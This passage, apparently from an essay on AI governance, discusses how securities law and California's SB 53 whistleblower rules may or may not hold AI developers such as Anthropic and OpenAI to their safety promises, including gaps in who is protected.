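Investors can also sue a listed company, which now includes Anthropic as well as Google and Meta, for misleading them about something that matters to its share value. American law protects many predictions that come with adequate warnings, but not those made in an initial public offering, so Anthropic had to be more careful in its prospectus than it needs to be in later forecasts. Courts also tend to treat vague optimism as puffery that no sensible investor relies on. A company therefore risks little by saying it takes safety seriously, and more by publishing the exact share of its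 compute that goes to safety. Unless regulators require such figures, securities law may encourage companies to stay vague. The law is also meant to protect shareholders, who may even profit when a company breaks an expensive safety promise.

Staff are often the first to know that a company has broken a promise. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or that the company has violated SB 53. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

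The list of protected recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators, so the law might not have helped the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, whose contacts with outside evaluators were part of the dispute. It also may not help an employee who allocates chips and knows that an alignment team is getting a tenth of its promised compute. That employee might not count as safety staff, and would have to reasonably believe that the shortfall created a catastrophic danger or broke the act.
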